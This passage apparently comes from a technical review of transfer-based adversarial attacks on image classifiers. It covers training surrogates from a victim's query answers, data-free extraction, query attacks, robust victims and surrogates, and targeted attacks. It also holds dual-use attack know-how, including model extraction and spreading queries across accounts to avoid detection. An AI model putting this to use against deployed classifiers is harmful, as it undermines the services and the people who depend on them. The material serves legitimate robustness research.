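Odds and BUZz can refuse to classify an image by labelling it "manipulated". Mahmood and colleagues counted refusals as failed attacks and left refused images out of the surrogate's training set. They suggest that refusals weaken the adaptive attack by reducing its training data. This fits the results for BUZz, whose adaptive surrogates did slightly worse than the pure ones. Both defences also reject many legitimate images, which is one reason for their low ordinary accuracy.

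On Fashion-MNIST the results are more uniform. Without the correction, adaptive MI-FGSM fools seven of the defences on 81% to 94% of images, compared with 56% to 68% for the pure attack. It succeeds on 58% to 66% of images against BaRT and on 8% against BUZz-8.

Each result in these comparisons seems to come from a single trained surrogate, so chance variation in training could shift it by several points. The study's main purpose was to rank the defences, and the two attacks rank them fairly similarly. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that seven of the nine defences add less than 25 points of accuracy on each dataset.

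### When labelled images are scarce

Mahmood and colleagues repeated the adaptive attack with smaller random subsets of the training data. The table shows MI-FGSM's success against the undefended victims. Each query count is based on an assumed four rounds.

| Share of training images | Queries, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-10 | Queries, Fashion-MNIST | Success, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
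| 1% | 4,000 | 20.7 | 4,800 | 52.5 |
| 25% | 100,000 | 40.3 | 120,000 | 86.5 |
| 50% | 200,000 | 57.4 | 240,000 | 89.3 |
| 75% | 300,000 | 60.8 | 360,000 | 88.6 |
| 100% | 400,000 | 74.1 | 480,000 | 88.9 |
| Pure attack, all images (corrected) | 0 | 58.4 | 0 | 61.6 |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who has half the images and makes 200,000 queries does as well as one who has all the images and their correct labels. The adaptive attack is weak when it starts from 500 seed images, even after eightfold augmentation, so images made by stepping along the Jacobian evidently can't replace real photographs.

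Queries are far more useful on Fashion-MNIST. With a quarter of the images, the attack is 25 points stronger than the pure attack, and more data adds almost nothing. Even a surrogate trained with 600 images and 4,800 queries comes within 9 points of one trained on 60,000 correctly labeled images. The difference between the datasets may come from the task, but the surrogate also resembles the VGG-16 victim more than the ResNet-56 victim, because it is a plain stack of small convolutions without skip connections.

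Additional data helps the attack more against some defended networks than others. Against k-WTA on CIFAR-10, the success rate rises from 22.5% with 1% of the images to 66.1% with a quarter and 81.5% with half. Against BUZz-8, it rises from under 1% to 7.4% over the whole range.

The best choice of attack also depends on the surrogate's quality. On a surrogate trained with 1% of Fashion-MNIST, single-step FGSM succeeds on 71.0% of images, 18 points more than MI-FGSM. With all the data, FGSM trails MI-FGSM by 12 points. MI-FGSM's many small steps probably overfit a poor surrogate. The best attack on a well-trained public surrogate may therefore not be the best on one trained from a few hundred seeds.

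This series still lacks a run of the pure attack with the same reduced shares of data. Without it, the table shows how the adaptive attack weakens with fewer images, but not whether queries become more valuable.

### Probabilities instead of labels

A hard label is the victim's top class alone. A soft label is its whole list of probabilities, and the surrogate learns from it by minimising

$$-\sum_k p_v(k|x)\,\log p_s(k|x)$$

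where p_v and p_s are the victim's and the surrogate's probabilities for class k. The loss is lowest when the surrogate reproduces all the probabilities. A victim that gives "cat" 0.99 for one picture and 0.55 for another returns the same hard label twice, but the soft labels reveal that the second picture is near a boundary and which class lies on the other side.

Amazon's digit classifier returned probabilities, but Papernot and colleagues kept only the top class to stay within their threat model. For each class, a logistic regression on 784 pixels has one weight per pixel and one bias. As with victim C, the probabilities from 785 suitable queries would reveal all the weights and biases up to a constant that doesn't affect the answers, provided that the service rounds little and doesn't transform the pixels first. Using only the labels from 800 queries, Papernot and colleagues obtained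 a surrogate that was useful but far from exact.

The advantage of soft labels over hard labels is less certain for a deep network. A network often gives the correct class a probability close to one on its own training images, so its soft labels there are nearly hard. The two kinds of label differ more on images that fall between classes. Mahmood and colleagues queried only for hard labels, so their results don't measure the advantage of soft ones.

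Soft labels can also help when they come from a network other than the victim. The Dark Surrogate Model trains a surrogate on the probabilities of a public network, the *teacher*, without querying the victim. It mixes pictures together to make those probabilities less one-sided. The method reportedly averages 58.3% in the 2026 benchmark, where Wang and colleagues measured 38.3% for MI-FGSM on an ordinary ResNet-50.

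If that figure is right, soft labels and mixed images together add about 20 points without providing any information about the victim. A surrogate trained this way presumably has smoother gradients and fewer peculiarities. The benchmark's comparison with MI-FGSM doesn't separate the effect of the soft labels from that of the mixing. It also doesn't show whether the retraining is worthwhile, since MEF does far better on an unmodified network.

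Suppose attacks transfer 20 points better from a surrogate trained on the victim's probabilities than from one trained on correct labels. The improvement could come from learning how that victim behaves, or from training on soft labels from any network. To separate the two, an experiment would need a third surrogate, trained on a public network's probabilities for the same images. Only the first surrogate's lead over the third would justify querying the victim.

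### Surrogates without any images

Data-free methods also remove the need for seed images. The best-known is DaST (data-free substitute training), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020. A second network, the *generator*, turns random numbers into images. The victim labels these images, and the surrogate trains on those labels. The generator is trained to produce images on which the surrogate and the victim disagree, so each round concentrates on what the surrogate has not yet learned. Another term in the generator's loss makes it cover all the classes, because it might otherwise produce images from only a few.

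Training the generator requires the gradient of the disagreement between the surrogate and the victim, but the attacker can compute only the surrogate's part. DaST uses that part alone. In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021), Truong and colleagues also estimated the victim's part by querying slightly different versions of each generated image. This brings the gradient closer to its true value but adds queries to every update. They allowed 20 million queries for CIFAR-10, fifty times as many as the adaptive attack by Mahmood and colleagues used with the full training set.

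Attackers rarely have no images at all. When Papernot and colleagues replaced genuine MNIST seeds with 100 digits they drew by hand, the attack's success rate fell by less than six percentage points. Suitable images are also easy to find for most tasks, and the checkpoint surrogates fooled CIFAR-10 victims almost as often when trained on ImageNet images instead. Data-free training is a reasonable choice for specialised images that an attacker cannot collect, such as medical scans, if the attacker can query the victim millions of times. For ordinary photographs, an attacker would train a surrogate on similar public images, so comparing data-free methods only with each other omits a relevant baseline.

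### Using queries while altering the image

Papernot's attacker finishes training the surrogate before attacking any image. Other methods query the victim on the image under attack and use the outputs to correct the surrogate or to change how they combine several surrogates.

LeBA (2020) searches for a successful change by trying small steps and keeping those that lower the victim's probability for the true class. A surrogate's gradient suggests which steps to try. The results then serve as training data: if a step δ changed the victim's log-probability by a certain amount, the surrogate's gradient at that image should predict the same change. In outline, LeBA adjusts the surrogate to reduce

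$$\Big(\delta \cdot \nabla_x \log p_s(y|x) - \big[\log p_v(y|x+\delta) - \log p_v(y|x)\big]\Big)^2$$

LeBA trains the surrogate directly for gradient alignment, which Demontis and colleagues identified as one of the conditions for transfer. Papernot's procedure only encourages alignment indirectly, by training the surrogate to match the victim's predicted labels. LeBA needs the victim's output probabilities, because the predicted label usually doesn't change after a small change to the image.

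QueryNet (2021) uses several surrogates. Each generates an altered version of the image, and together they predict which version is most likely to fool the victim, so the attacker submits only that one. The attacker then trains all the surrogates on the victim's output, and QueryNet also adapts their architectures as outputs accumulate. The attacker reuses the trained surrogates on later images, so the average number of queries should fall during a long attack.

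BASES (2022) attacks a fixed set of public networks instead of training a surrogate. It uses a weighted loss over the networks, submits the resulting image to the victim and adjusts the weights according to the victim's output. An ensemble of twenty networks has only twenty weights to search, far fewer than the pixel values in an image, so a few queries can be enough. The method depends on some combination of the public networks resembling the victim, and it cannot learn a behaviour that none of them has.

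The three methods differ in how long information from the victim stays useful. LeBA and QueryNet use it to improve surrogates, which the attacker can keep for later images. BASES uses it to choose ensemble weights for each image separately, although weights that worked on the previous image are a sensible starting point.

### Would a direct attack make better use of the queries?

A direct query attack needs no surrogate. It estimates the victim's gradient from how the victim's outputs change between slightly different images, or it tries random changes and keeps those that help. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* describes such an attack on content-moderation models from the company Clarifai. The attack succeeded on 95.2% of a chosen set of images, with around 200 queries and a minute of computing per image.

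Training a surrogate takes a fixed number of queries, after which attacking a new image requires no more, while a direct attack needs queries for every image. At 200 queries per image, Papernot's 2,000 queries would cover ten images, and the 400,000 of the adaptive CIFAR-10 attack would cover 2,000.

A fair comparison should start both attackers with the pure surrogate, since it needs no queries. On CIFAR-10 it fools the victim on about 58% of images. Retraining it with 400,000 queries raises that by about 15 percentage points. Alternatively, the attacker could use the same queries to attack the images that failed to transfer, as Suya and colleagues did with the Square Attack. At Clarifai's rates, this would fool the victim on another 1,900 images.

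| Images to attack | Extra successes from retraining | Extra successes from direct queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 400 |
| 5,000 | 770 | 1,900 |
| 12,000 | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| 50,000 | 7,700 | 1,900 |

The direct attack therefore does better up to about 12,000 images. On Fashion-MNIST, where 120,000 queries gained 25 points, it does better only up to about 2,300. These estimates assume that a rate measured on a commercial service's chosen images also holds for small images that resisted a transfer attack. The resisting images are probably harder, but the combined attack averaged 117 queries in the tests by Suya and colleagues, which suggests that 200 is not wildly optimistic.

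Training a surrogate has an advantage over attacking the victim directly when the victim returns only hard labels or adds randomness. With hard labels, a direct attack has to locate the class boundary by repeated trial, which usually takes many more queries than following probabilities. Randomness can hide the small differences that a direct attack relies on. Mahmood and colleagues left direct attacks out of their study for this reason, citing evidence that slight noise on the input may be enough to stop them. Their adaptive surrogates still improved attacks on BaRT-1 and DistC, both of which use randomness.

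Secrecy may matter more than the number of queries. A direct attack sends long runs of nearly identical images, which an operator can look for. Papernot and colleagues argue that the queries for training a surrogate are hard to detect because the attacker can spread them across several accounts. The attacker can also send these queries weeks before the attack. However, the synthetic images that Papernot and colleagues use are unusual, and 400,000 of them would be conspicuous on most paid services.

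Choosing among public networks takes far fewer queries than training a surrogate on the victim's labels. Trying ten surrogates on 100 images each takes 1,000 queries and measures each success rate to within about five points. Neither Papernot and colleagues nor Mahmood and colleagues chose the plain attack's surrogate this way, so training on the victim's labels has yet to be compared with the strongest simple alternative that has the same access.

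## Adversarially trained victims and robust surrogates

Trying several ready-made surrogates matters most when the victim may be adversarially trained, because a surrogate that works well against ordinary victims is then nearly useless. Ordinary training minimises the loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst change within a budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

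Here θ stands for the network's weights. At each training step, an attack such as PGD searches for the change δ to each image that most raises the current network's loss, and the optimiser then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images.

### Why a standard network's gradients are a poor guide

A linear classifier shows what this does to the weights. Suppose a typical cat picture lies 0.3 above the midpoint between cats and dogs at one pixel, and 0.02 above it at each of 100 others. A classifier with a weight of 1 on every pixel gives this picture a score of 0.3 + 2.0 = 2.3. An attack with a budget of 0.05 per pixel lowers the score by 101 × 0.05 = 5.05, so the classifier labels the altered picture a dog.

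Each of the 100 weak pixels adds 0.02 to the score of an ordinary picture, but an attack can lower the score by 0.05 by changing that pixel. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weak pixels' weights towards zero. If only the strong pixel keeps its weight, the robust classifier loses most of its evidence and the score is 0.3. The attack can lower that only to 0.25, so the classifier still gives the right answer.

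The weak pixels represent non-robust features. Changing them produces almost all of the effect of an attack on the first classifier but has no effect on the second. In a photograph, weak and strong patterns overlap in the same pixels. The weak patterns probably dominate a standard network's gradient, so the gradient's sign at a given pixel predicts the sign of the robust network's gradient little better than chance.

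Adversarial training thus reduces both the size of the victim's gradients and their alignment with the surrogate's, the two quantities that Demontis and colleagues connected with transfer. The smaller gradients hinder both white-box and transfer attacks, but the misalignment hinders only transfer attacks and is the greater obstacle to them.

### Fourteen attacks at a budget of 4/255

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested this in *RobustBlack* on 5,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the usual size. Their victims were a standard ResNet-50 and nine robust networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. Ten of the attacks do not query the victim while altering the image. These ten used a standard WideResNet-50-2, a ResNet with wider layers, as the surrogate, and the iterative ones ran for ten steps.

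The other four attacks query the victim about each image. Square and SignFlip use no surrogate. Square changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, as measured by the victim's probabilities, while SignFlip uses only the victim's labels. BASES reweights an ensemble, here of ten standard networks. TREMBA trains a generator of perturbations on four standard networks, then uses the victim's answers to search among the generator's outputs.

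An attack succeeds if it changes the victim's prediction from the one it made on the unaltered image, so existing errors do not count. The table gives success rates for three of the victims. Swin-L, a large transformer, was the most robust network on the leaderboard at the time. AutoAttack, the white-box benchmark, is a fixed set of strong attacks with full access to the victim.

| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
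|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.77 | 1.68 | 0.56 |
| DI | 71.31 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| VMI-FGSM | 66.79 | 1.89 | 0.55 |
| Ghost Networks | 64.53 | 1.69 | 0.49 |
| LGV | 90.11 | 2.92 | 1.03 |
| BASES (queries) | 81.08 | 2.83 | 1.26 |
| TREMBA (queries) | 89.56 | 3.56 | 1.25 |
| Square (queries) | 79.04 | 16.05 | 8.65 |
| AutoAttack (white-box) | – | 43.84 | 25.98 |

AutoAttack fools the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 44% of images, so many images have adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. A standard surrogate's gradients hardly ever lead to them. With at most 1,000 queries per image, Square succeeds several times as often as any attack that relies on a surrogate.

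The refinements from earlier sections lose nearly all their value here. MI-FGSM changes 84 of the 5,000 answers (1.68%). VMI-FGSM changes about ten more, although it computes six gradients per step in this test. The study doesn't include I-FGSM, but momentum can hardly have added more than 1.68 points. Some of the changed answers may come from images already so near a class boundary that almost any disturbance would change the answer. Even a universal perturbation, which is the same for every image, changes 1.02% of the answers.

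Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness against AutoAttack is a fair proxy for robustness against black-box attacks. This holds across the whole set of victims, with some exceptions. AutoAttack fools the adversarially trained ResNet-18 more often than the ResNet-50 (50.53% against 43.84%), but MI-FGSM fools it less often (1.28%). A larger exception is a defence that combines a robust network with a standard one. AutoAttack fools it slightly less often than Swin-L, but MI-FGSM succeeds on 2.03% of images and BASES on 4.77%, nearly four times their rates on Swin-L. The standard network probably makes the defence more vulnerable to attacks from standard surrogates.

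### Larger budgets and more steps

Against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, a bigger budget raises the success rate more than a better attack does. The table shows success on this model as the budget grows, with the standard ResNet-50 in the last column for comparison.

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, five times the steps | Standard victim, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1.53 | 3.53 | 10.52 | 12.67 | 88.79 |
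| VMI-FGSM | 1.66 | 3.97 | 12.74 | 14.82 | 94.79 |
| TI | 2.30 | 4.68 | 15.61 | 18.69 | 83.53 |
| LGV | 1.33 | 5.25 | 15.16 | 16.39 | 99.66 |
| TREMBA | 3.56 | 9.52 | 32.67 | – | 99.84 |

The rates at 4/255 differ slightly from those in the previous table, most for LGV (1.33% against 2.92%), and Djilani and colleagues do not explain why. Such differences are not a safe basis for ranking the attacks at budgets this small.

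Quadrupling the perturbation budget raises MI-FGSM's success rate sevenfold. Using five times as many steps adds only about two percentage points. TI, which blurs the gradient, is the weakest of these attacks on the standard victim but the strongest zero-query attack on the robust one. Blurring removes fine detail from the perturbation, and a network that has learned to ignore fine detail would respond mainly to what remains. Doubling TREMBA's queries raises its success rate from 32.67% to 37.79%. BASES, whose surrogates are all standard networks, gains only 0.3 points from the same doubling.

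More steps have even less effect against Swin-L. At 16/255, MI-FGSM's success rate rises from 3.43% to 3.61%, and VMI-FGSM's falls from 5.07% to 4.64%.

### How much of the benchmark's 40% is error on clean images?

These rates look inconsistent with the 2026 benchmark, in which I-FGSM has a success rate of 39.7% against an adversarially trained network and MI-FGSM has 40.6%. The benchmark uses a budget of 16/255, but Djilani and colleagues measured only about 10% for MI-FGSM at the same budget. Most of the difference must come from images that the network misclassifies even when they are unaltered, because Wang and colleagues count those errors as successes.

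The network's error rate on unaltered images is probably between about 34% and 38.4%. The upper figure is its error rate under ADA, an attack that trains a generator, and is the lowest for any untargeted attack on this network. The clean error rate is unlikely to be higher, because attacks rarely correct more errors than they cause. The lower figure assumes that MI-FGSM turns 10.5% of correct answers into errors, since it changed 10.5% of all answers in *RobustBlack*. The error rate under MI-FGSM is 40.6%, so the clean error rate *e* satisfies *e* + 0.105(1 − *e*) = 0.406, which gives 34%. This estimate would be higher if correct answers are harder to change than wrong ones, which is likely.

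So roughly 34 to 38 of MI-FGSM's 40.6 points are errors the network makes without any attack. This is only an estimate, because the two studies used different robust networks and surrogates. The table applies the usual correction for these errors at both ends of the range.

| Attack | Published rate | Corrected, if clean error is 34% | Corrected, if clean error is 38.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 9 | 2 |
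| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 10 | 4 |
| MEF | 47.6 | 21 | 15 |
| PGN | 49.0 | 23 | 17 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 41 | 37 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 56 | 53 |

Correcting for clean errors lowers every success rate but widens the relative gaps between the attacks. OPS's published rate is one and a half times that of MI-FGSM, and its corrected rate is at least four times as high. OPS and DRA are exceptions to the rule that surrogates without adversarial training are ineffective against robust victims, at least at 16/255. DRA fine-tunes its surrogate's gradients, which may bring them closer to those of a robust network.

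*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports that its 17 defended ImageNet victims misclassify 28.34% of unaltered images. Under nine attacks from undefended surrogates at 4/255, the average error rate is 30.04%, so clean errors make up 94% of a figure that could be mistaken for the attack success rate. OPS, the best of the nine, adds 3.67 points to the clean error rate.

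### Robust surrogates

An attacker can also download the robust networks on the leaderboard and use them as surrogates. Djilani and colleagues tested whether this helps by comparing a standard WideResNet-101-2 with an adversarially trained one. For the two ensemble attacks, they also used a robust Swin-B, a smaller relative of Swin-L. The budget was again 4/255. Each cell gives the success rate from standard surrogates, then from robust ones.

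| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-18 | Robust ConvNeXt-L | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.62 → 15.96 | 0.98 → 12.44 | 0.60 → 9.67 | 0.51 → 8.94 |
| DI | 65.95 → 15.28 | 1.51 → 13.83 | 0.92 → 9.74 | 0.88 → 8.72 |
| VMI-FGSM | 61.22 → 16.47 | 1.29 → 12.54 | 0.70 → 9.71 | 0.74 → 8.95 |
| Ghost Networks | 49.36 → 17.95 | 1.13 → 14.15 | 0.48 → 9.23 | 0.53 → 8.16 |
| LGV | 87.39 → 81.34 | 2.17 → 2.78 | 1.05 → 1.60 | 1.10 → 1.57 |
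| BASES | 81.08 → 17.94 | 2.36 → 11.95 | 1.16 → 12.02 | 1.26 → 12.55 |

Robust surrogates raise the attack success rate by about 6.4 points across all the attacks and robust victims tested, but lower it by about 35 points against the standard victim. For MI-FGSM on Swin-L, changing the surrogate raises the success rate more than 17-fold without any extra gradient computations.

Once the surrogate is robust, the refinements make little difference. On Swin-L, MI-FGSM, DI and VMI-FGSM are within a quarter of a percentage point of each other, probably because a robust network's gradients are already smooth and leave few irregularities to average out. BASES does better, but its surrogates include Swin-B, which has the same design as the victim and comes from the same research team. Its rise from 1.26% to 12.55% therefore shows the effect of a closely related robust surrogate, which an attacker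 will not always have.

LGV hardly gains from starting with a robust network, because its extra training at a high learning rate removes the robustness. Djilani and colleagues took ten sets of weights from that training and found that white-box AutoAttack fooled all ten networks on every image, while ten ghost networks made from the same robust network kept an average accuracy of 51.54%. LGV started from the robust surrogate still fools the standard victim on 81% of images because the extra training has already turned the surrogate into an ordinary network.

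The gradients follow the same pattern. Djilani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between surrogates' and victims' gradients on 1,000 images. Robust victims' gradients were more closely aligned with those of robust surrogates than with those of standard ones, even when the architectures differed greatly.

Fenaux and colleagues confirm the effect on many more victims. For each dataset, they compared a middling defended surrogate from the leaderboard with undefended surrogates. The table shows how many percentage points each attack adds to the defended victims' clean error rate. The budget is 8/255 for the 66 defended victims on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the 17 on ImageNet.

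| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended surrogate | CIFAR-10, defended surrogate | ImageNet, undefended surrogate | ImageNet, defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, on the surrogate | 1.59 | 12.77 | 0.92 | 4.75 |
| LGV | 3.06 | 6.37 | 1.94 | 2.54 |
| OPS | 4.61 | 10.12 | 3.67 | 6.77 |
| Admix | 4.25 | 15.56 | 2.15 | 7.61 |
| PGN | 3.74 | 16.02 | 1.88 | 7.66 |
| VNI-FGSM | 3.40 | 17.19 | 1.67 | 8.07 |

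VNI-FGSM combines variance tuning with the look-ahead form of momentum. AutoAttack contains nothing designed to help transfer, so it is the study's closest equivalent to the plain attack. It does more damage from a defended surrogate than any of the refined attacks does from an undefended one. Against a robust victim, the choice of surrogate therefore matters more than refining the attack. Refinement still helps, since VNI-FGSM adds 3.3 points more than AutoAttack on ImageNet when both use the defended surrogate. This gain fits poorly with the near-ties in *RobustBlack*, but those compare refined attacks with MI-FGSM, which already has momentum.

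Fenaux and colleagues tested whether more robust surrogates work better. They ranked the defended CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under white-box AutoAttack, drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each one to attack all the others. For every attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and how well the attack transferred was between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that the surrogate's degree of robustness does not matter, but ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

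### Slightly robust surrogates

All the defended surrogates above were trained against full-strength attacks. Training against much weaker attacks produces a network between the standard and robust kinds. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) and *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) both studied such networks. According to Djilani and colleagues, the 2021 study found that adversarial images made on non-robust networks do not transfer to adversarially trained ones, and the 2024 study linked transfer to the smoothness of the surrogate and the similarity of the gradients.

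When the victim is a standard network, adversarially training the surrogate improves one of these two properties and worsens the other. It smooths the surrogate's loss, so an attack overfits to the surrogate less. It also stops the surrogate from using the non-robust features that a standard victim relies on, so the two models' gradients become less similar. Light adversarial training could provide much of the smoothness with only a small loss of similarity. Full-strength training is clearly too strong for MI-FGSM, whose success on the standard ResNet-50 falls from 52% to 16%.

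Against a strongly robust victim there is no such trade-off, since more adversarial training should improve both. Neither *RobustBlack* nor the study by Fenaux and colleagues includes mildly trained surrogates, so the best strength of adversarial training for a given victim is still unknown. Djilani and colleagues think the question matters less than it did, because mild training was a compromise to preserve accuracy and large modern networks can be robust without losing accuracy. Their argument is about which victims people will deploy, though, and an attacker who wants to fool a standard network can still benefit from a slightly robust surrogate.

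### Choosing a surrogate as a game

An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim is defended has to guess which kind of surrogate to use. Fenaux and colleagues model this as a game between two players. The defender deploys either an undefended or a defended network, and the attacker picks an undefended or a defended surrogate. The attacker's payoff is the victim's error rate under the attack, averaged over the networks of that kind, and the defender's payoff is the accuracy that remains. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the attacker's payoffs are:

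| Surrogate | Undefended victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

In the *Nash* version, both players choose without knowing the other's choice. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. No fixed pair of choices qualifies here, because the attacker wants to match the defender and the defender wants to avoid a match, so both have to randomise. If the defender deploys the undefended network with probability *q*, the attacker is indifferent between the two surrogates when

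$$58.16\,q + 30.01\,(1-q) = 34.84\,q + 36.41\,(1-q)$$

This gives *q* = 0.215 and an expected error rate of 36.07%. By the same reasoning, the attacker uses the undefended surrogate only 5.3% of the time.

In the *Stackelberg* version, the defender openly commits to one kind of network and the attacker responds. The defender's best choice is the defended network, which gives an error rate of 36.41%, 0.34 points higher than if the choice were hidden. Across nine attacks and two datasets, committing openly raises the error rate in 11 of the 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points.

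Fenaux and colleagues then let the attacker choose the attack as well as the surrogate, and compared the result with a game in which the attacker has only undefended surrogates.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error of defended victims | 12.28 | 28.34 |
| Expected error, undefended surrogates only | 16.89 | 32.01 |
| Expected error, free choice of surrogate | 29.47 | 36.23 |
| Added by the attack, undefended only | 4.61 | 3.67 |
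| Added by the attack, free choice | 17.19 | 7.89 |
| Ratio of the last two rows | 3.73 | 2.15 |

The headline figures of 3.73 and 2.15 are therefore ratios of the accuracy lost to the attack, after subtracting errors on clean images. The total error rate rises by a factor of only 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 1.13 on ImageNet. Subtracting the clean errors is the right way to measure the attack, and the resulting ratios support the paper's claim that benchmarks with only undefended surrogates have underestimated the danger to defended victims.

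Their argument that a defender gains by secrecy is weaker. When the attacker can choose the attack, secrecy gains the defender 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10. To gain this, the defender would have to run an undefended network 12% of the time, and OPS from an undefended surrogate makes that network misclassify 68% of images. If the victim answers queries, the attacker can also easily find out whether it is adversarially trained. Going by the rates in *RobustBlack*, twenty images made with MI-FGSM on a standard surrogate would change about ten of a standard ResNet-50's answers and probably none of an adversarially trained network's.

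The game also forces the attacker to pick one kind of surrogate, but an ensemble can contain both, as in the tests of CWA by Chen and colleagues. Those tests used a budget of 16/255, and their success rates on robust victims included images that the victims misclassified even without an attack. A mixed ensemble at 4/255 would be a natural next test, because it could make the choice unnecessary.

### Defending against public surrogates

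If attackers mostly use public networks as surrogates, a defender can prepare for those networks in particular. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence based on a game between an attacker who chooses among public surrogates and a defender who trains against them. The defence gives up protection against the worst possible change within the budget, so the victim doesn't have to ignore every fragile pattern and keeps almost all of its ordinary accuracy. The ensemble adversarial training in the 2017 momentum experiments used a similar idea.

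The evaluation covers 24 public models and 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, the PubDef network keeps 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained network.

The size of that lead is hard to reconcile with the later studies. In the tests by Fenaux and colleagues, the average defended ImageNet network classifies 63.5% of images correctly under the most damaging combination of attack and surrogate, slightly more than PubDef's 62%. Their defended networks include newer and more accurate ones, and their attacks also differ. PubDef's advantage over adversarial training may therefore be much smaller when compared with current robust networks than the original comparison suggests.

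The defence also depends on the attacker's surrogate resembling publicly available models. Sitawarin and colleagues define the threat as transfer from those models, which leaves out an attacker who trains a private surrogate on the victim's outputs.

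## Targeted attacks: when the plain attack rarely transfers

Nearly all the success rates given so far are for untargeted attacks. To make I-FGSM aim at a chosen label, the attacker computes the loss with that label instead of the true one and steps down the gradient instead of up. In early studies on ImageNet, targeted adversarial images transferred only when they were made using an ensemble of models.

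### One condition or many

Suppose a victim model's logits for a picture are 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "ambulance". Lowering the cat logit by 2 is enough for an untargeted attack, because "dog" becomes the top class. A targeted attack aiming for "ambulance" would still fail with the same change, because the ambulance logit is 3 below the dog logit.

In general, let z_j be the victim's logit for class j. For a small perturbation δ, the victim gives the target label t only if

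$$\delta \cdot (\nabla z_t - \nabla z_j) > z_j - z_t \quad \text{for every other class } j$$

On ImageNet, a targeted attack succeeds only if the target class outscores all 999 others, whereas an untargeted attack needs just one class to overtake the true one. Both kinds of perturbation have to point away from the true class on the surrogate and on the attacked network, but a targeted one also has to point towards the same new class on both. In *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) attribute the low success rates mainly to this second requirement, because the gradient directions from an image to a given class usually differ between networks.

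Targeted examples rarely transfer even between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. In Katzir and Elovici's digit experiment with such networks, targeted examples produced the chosen label about 2% of the time on average, and no image averaged above 60%. Those examples lay just across the surrogate's decision boundary, so a stronger attack would have done better.

### Cross-entropy against the logit loss

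A targeted attack with cross-entropy minimises minus the logarithm of the target's probability p_t on the surrogate. The alternative, the *logit loss*, is simply minus the target's logit:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1$$

$$L_{\text{logit}} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{logit}}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

| Target's probability on the surrogate | Cross-entropy gradient, target's logit | Cross-entropy gradient, all other logits together | Logit-loss gradient, target's logit |
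|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −1 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −1 |

The cross-entropy gradient shrinks fifty-fold between the two rows. At 0.99 the surrogate already classifies the image as the target, but a victim that responds more weakly to the same perturbation may need the surrogate's target logit to go much higher. With the logit loss, the attack continues to raise that logit.

The shrinking gradient cannot be the whole explanation, because I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both discard the gradient's size. The size would matter if momentum were implemented without the normalisation. A gradient computed at a probability of 0.99 would then count about a fiftieth as much in the running sum as one computed at 0.5, so the early steps would fix the direction for the rest of the attack.

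The two losses also differ in direction. With respect to the pixels, the cross-entropy gradient is

$$-(1-p_t)\Big[\nabla z_t - \sum_{j \neq t} q_j \nabla z_j\Big], \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}$$

so the attack raises the target's logit and also lowers those of the target's closest rivals on the surrogate. Another network may have different rivals. The logit loss drops this second term. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, also tried the loss from the C&W attack, which works on logits but does suppress other classes, and it did consistently worse than the logit loss. They suspect that the suppression gets in the way of raising the target's logit, which fits the explanation by direction.

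### Three hundred steps

Zhao, Liu and Larson mainly wanted to find out whether targeted transfer needed the elaborate methods then in use, which trained extra networks for every target class. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images with the target labels supplied in the dataset, a budget of 16/255 and steps of two brightness levels. Every attack in the main comparison combined momentum, TI and DI, so even the success rates in its cross-entropy rows are well above the plain attack's. The third loss, Po+Trip, is an earlier remedy for the fading gradient and makes the gradient grow during the attack.

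The table gives the targeted success rates from ResNet-50 after 20, 100 and 300 steps.

| Victim | Steps | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 20 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 29.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 100 | 39.4 | 53.0 | 63.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 300 | 42.6 | 54.7 | 72.5 |
| VGG-16 | 20 | 17.3 | 18.8 | 24.0 |
| VGG-16 | 100 | 27.3 | 34.2 | 55.7 |
| VGG-16 | 300 | 30.4 | 34.4 | 62.7 |
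| Inception-v3 | 20 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
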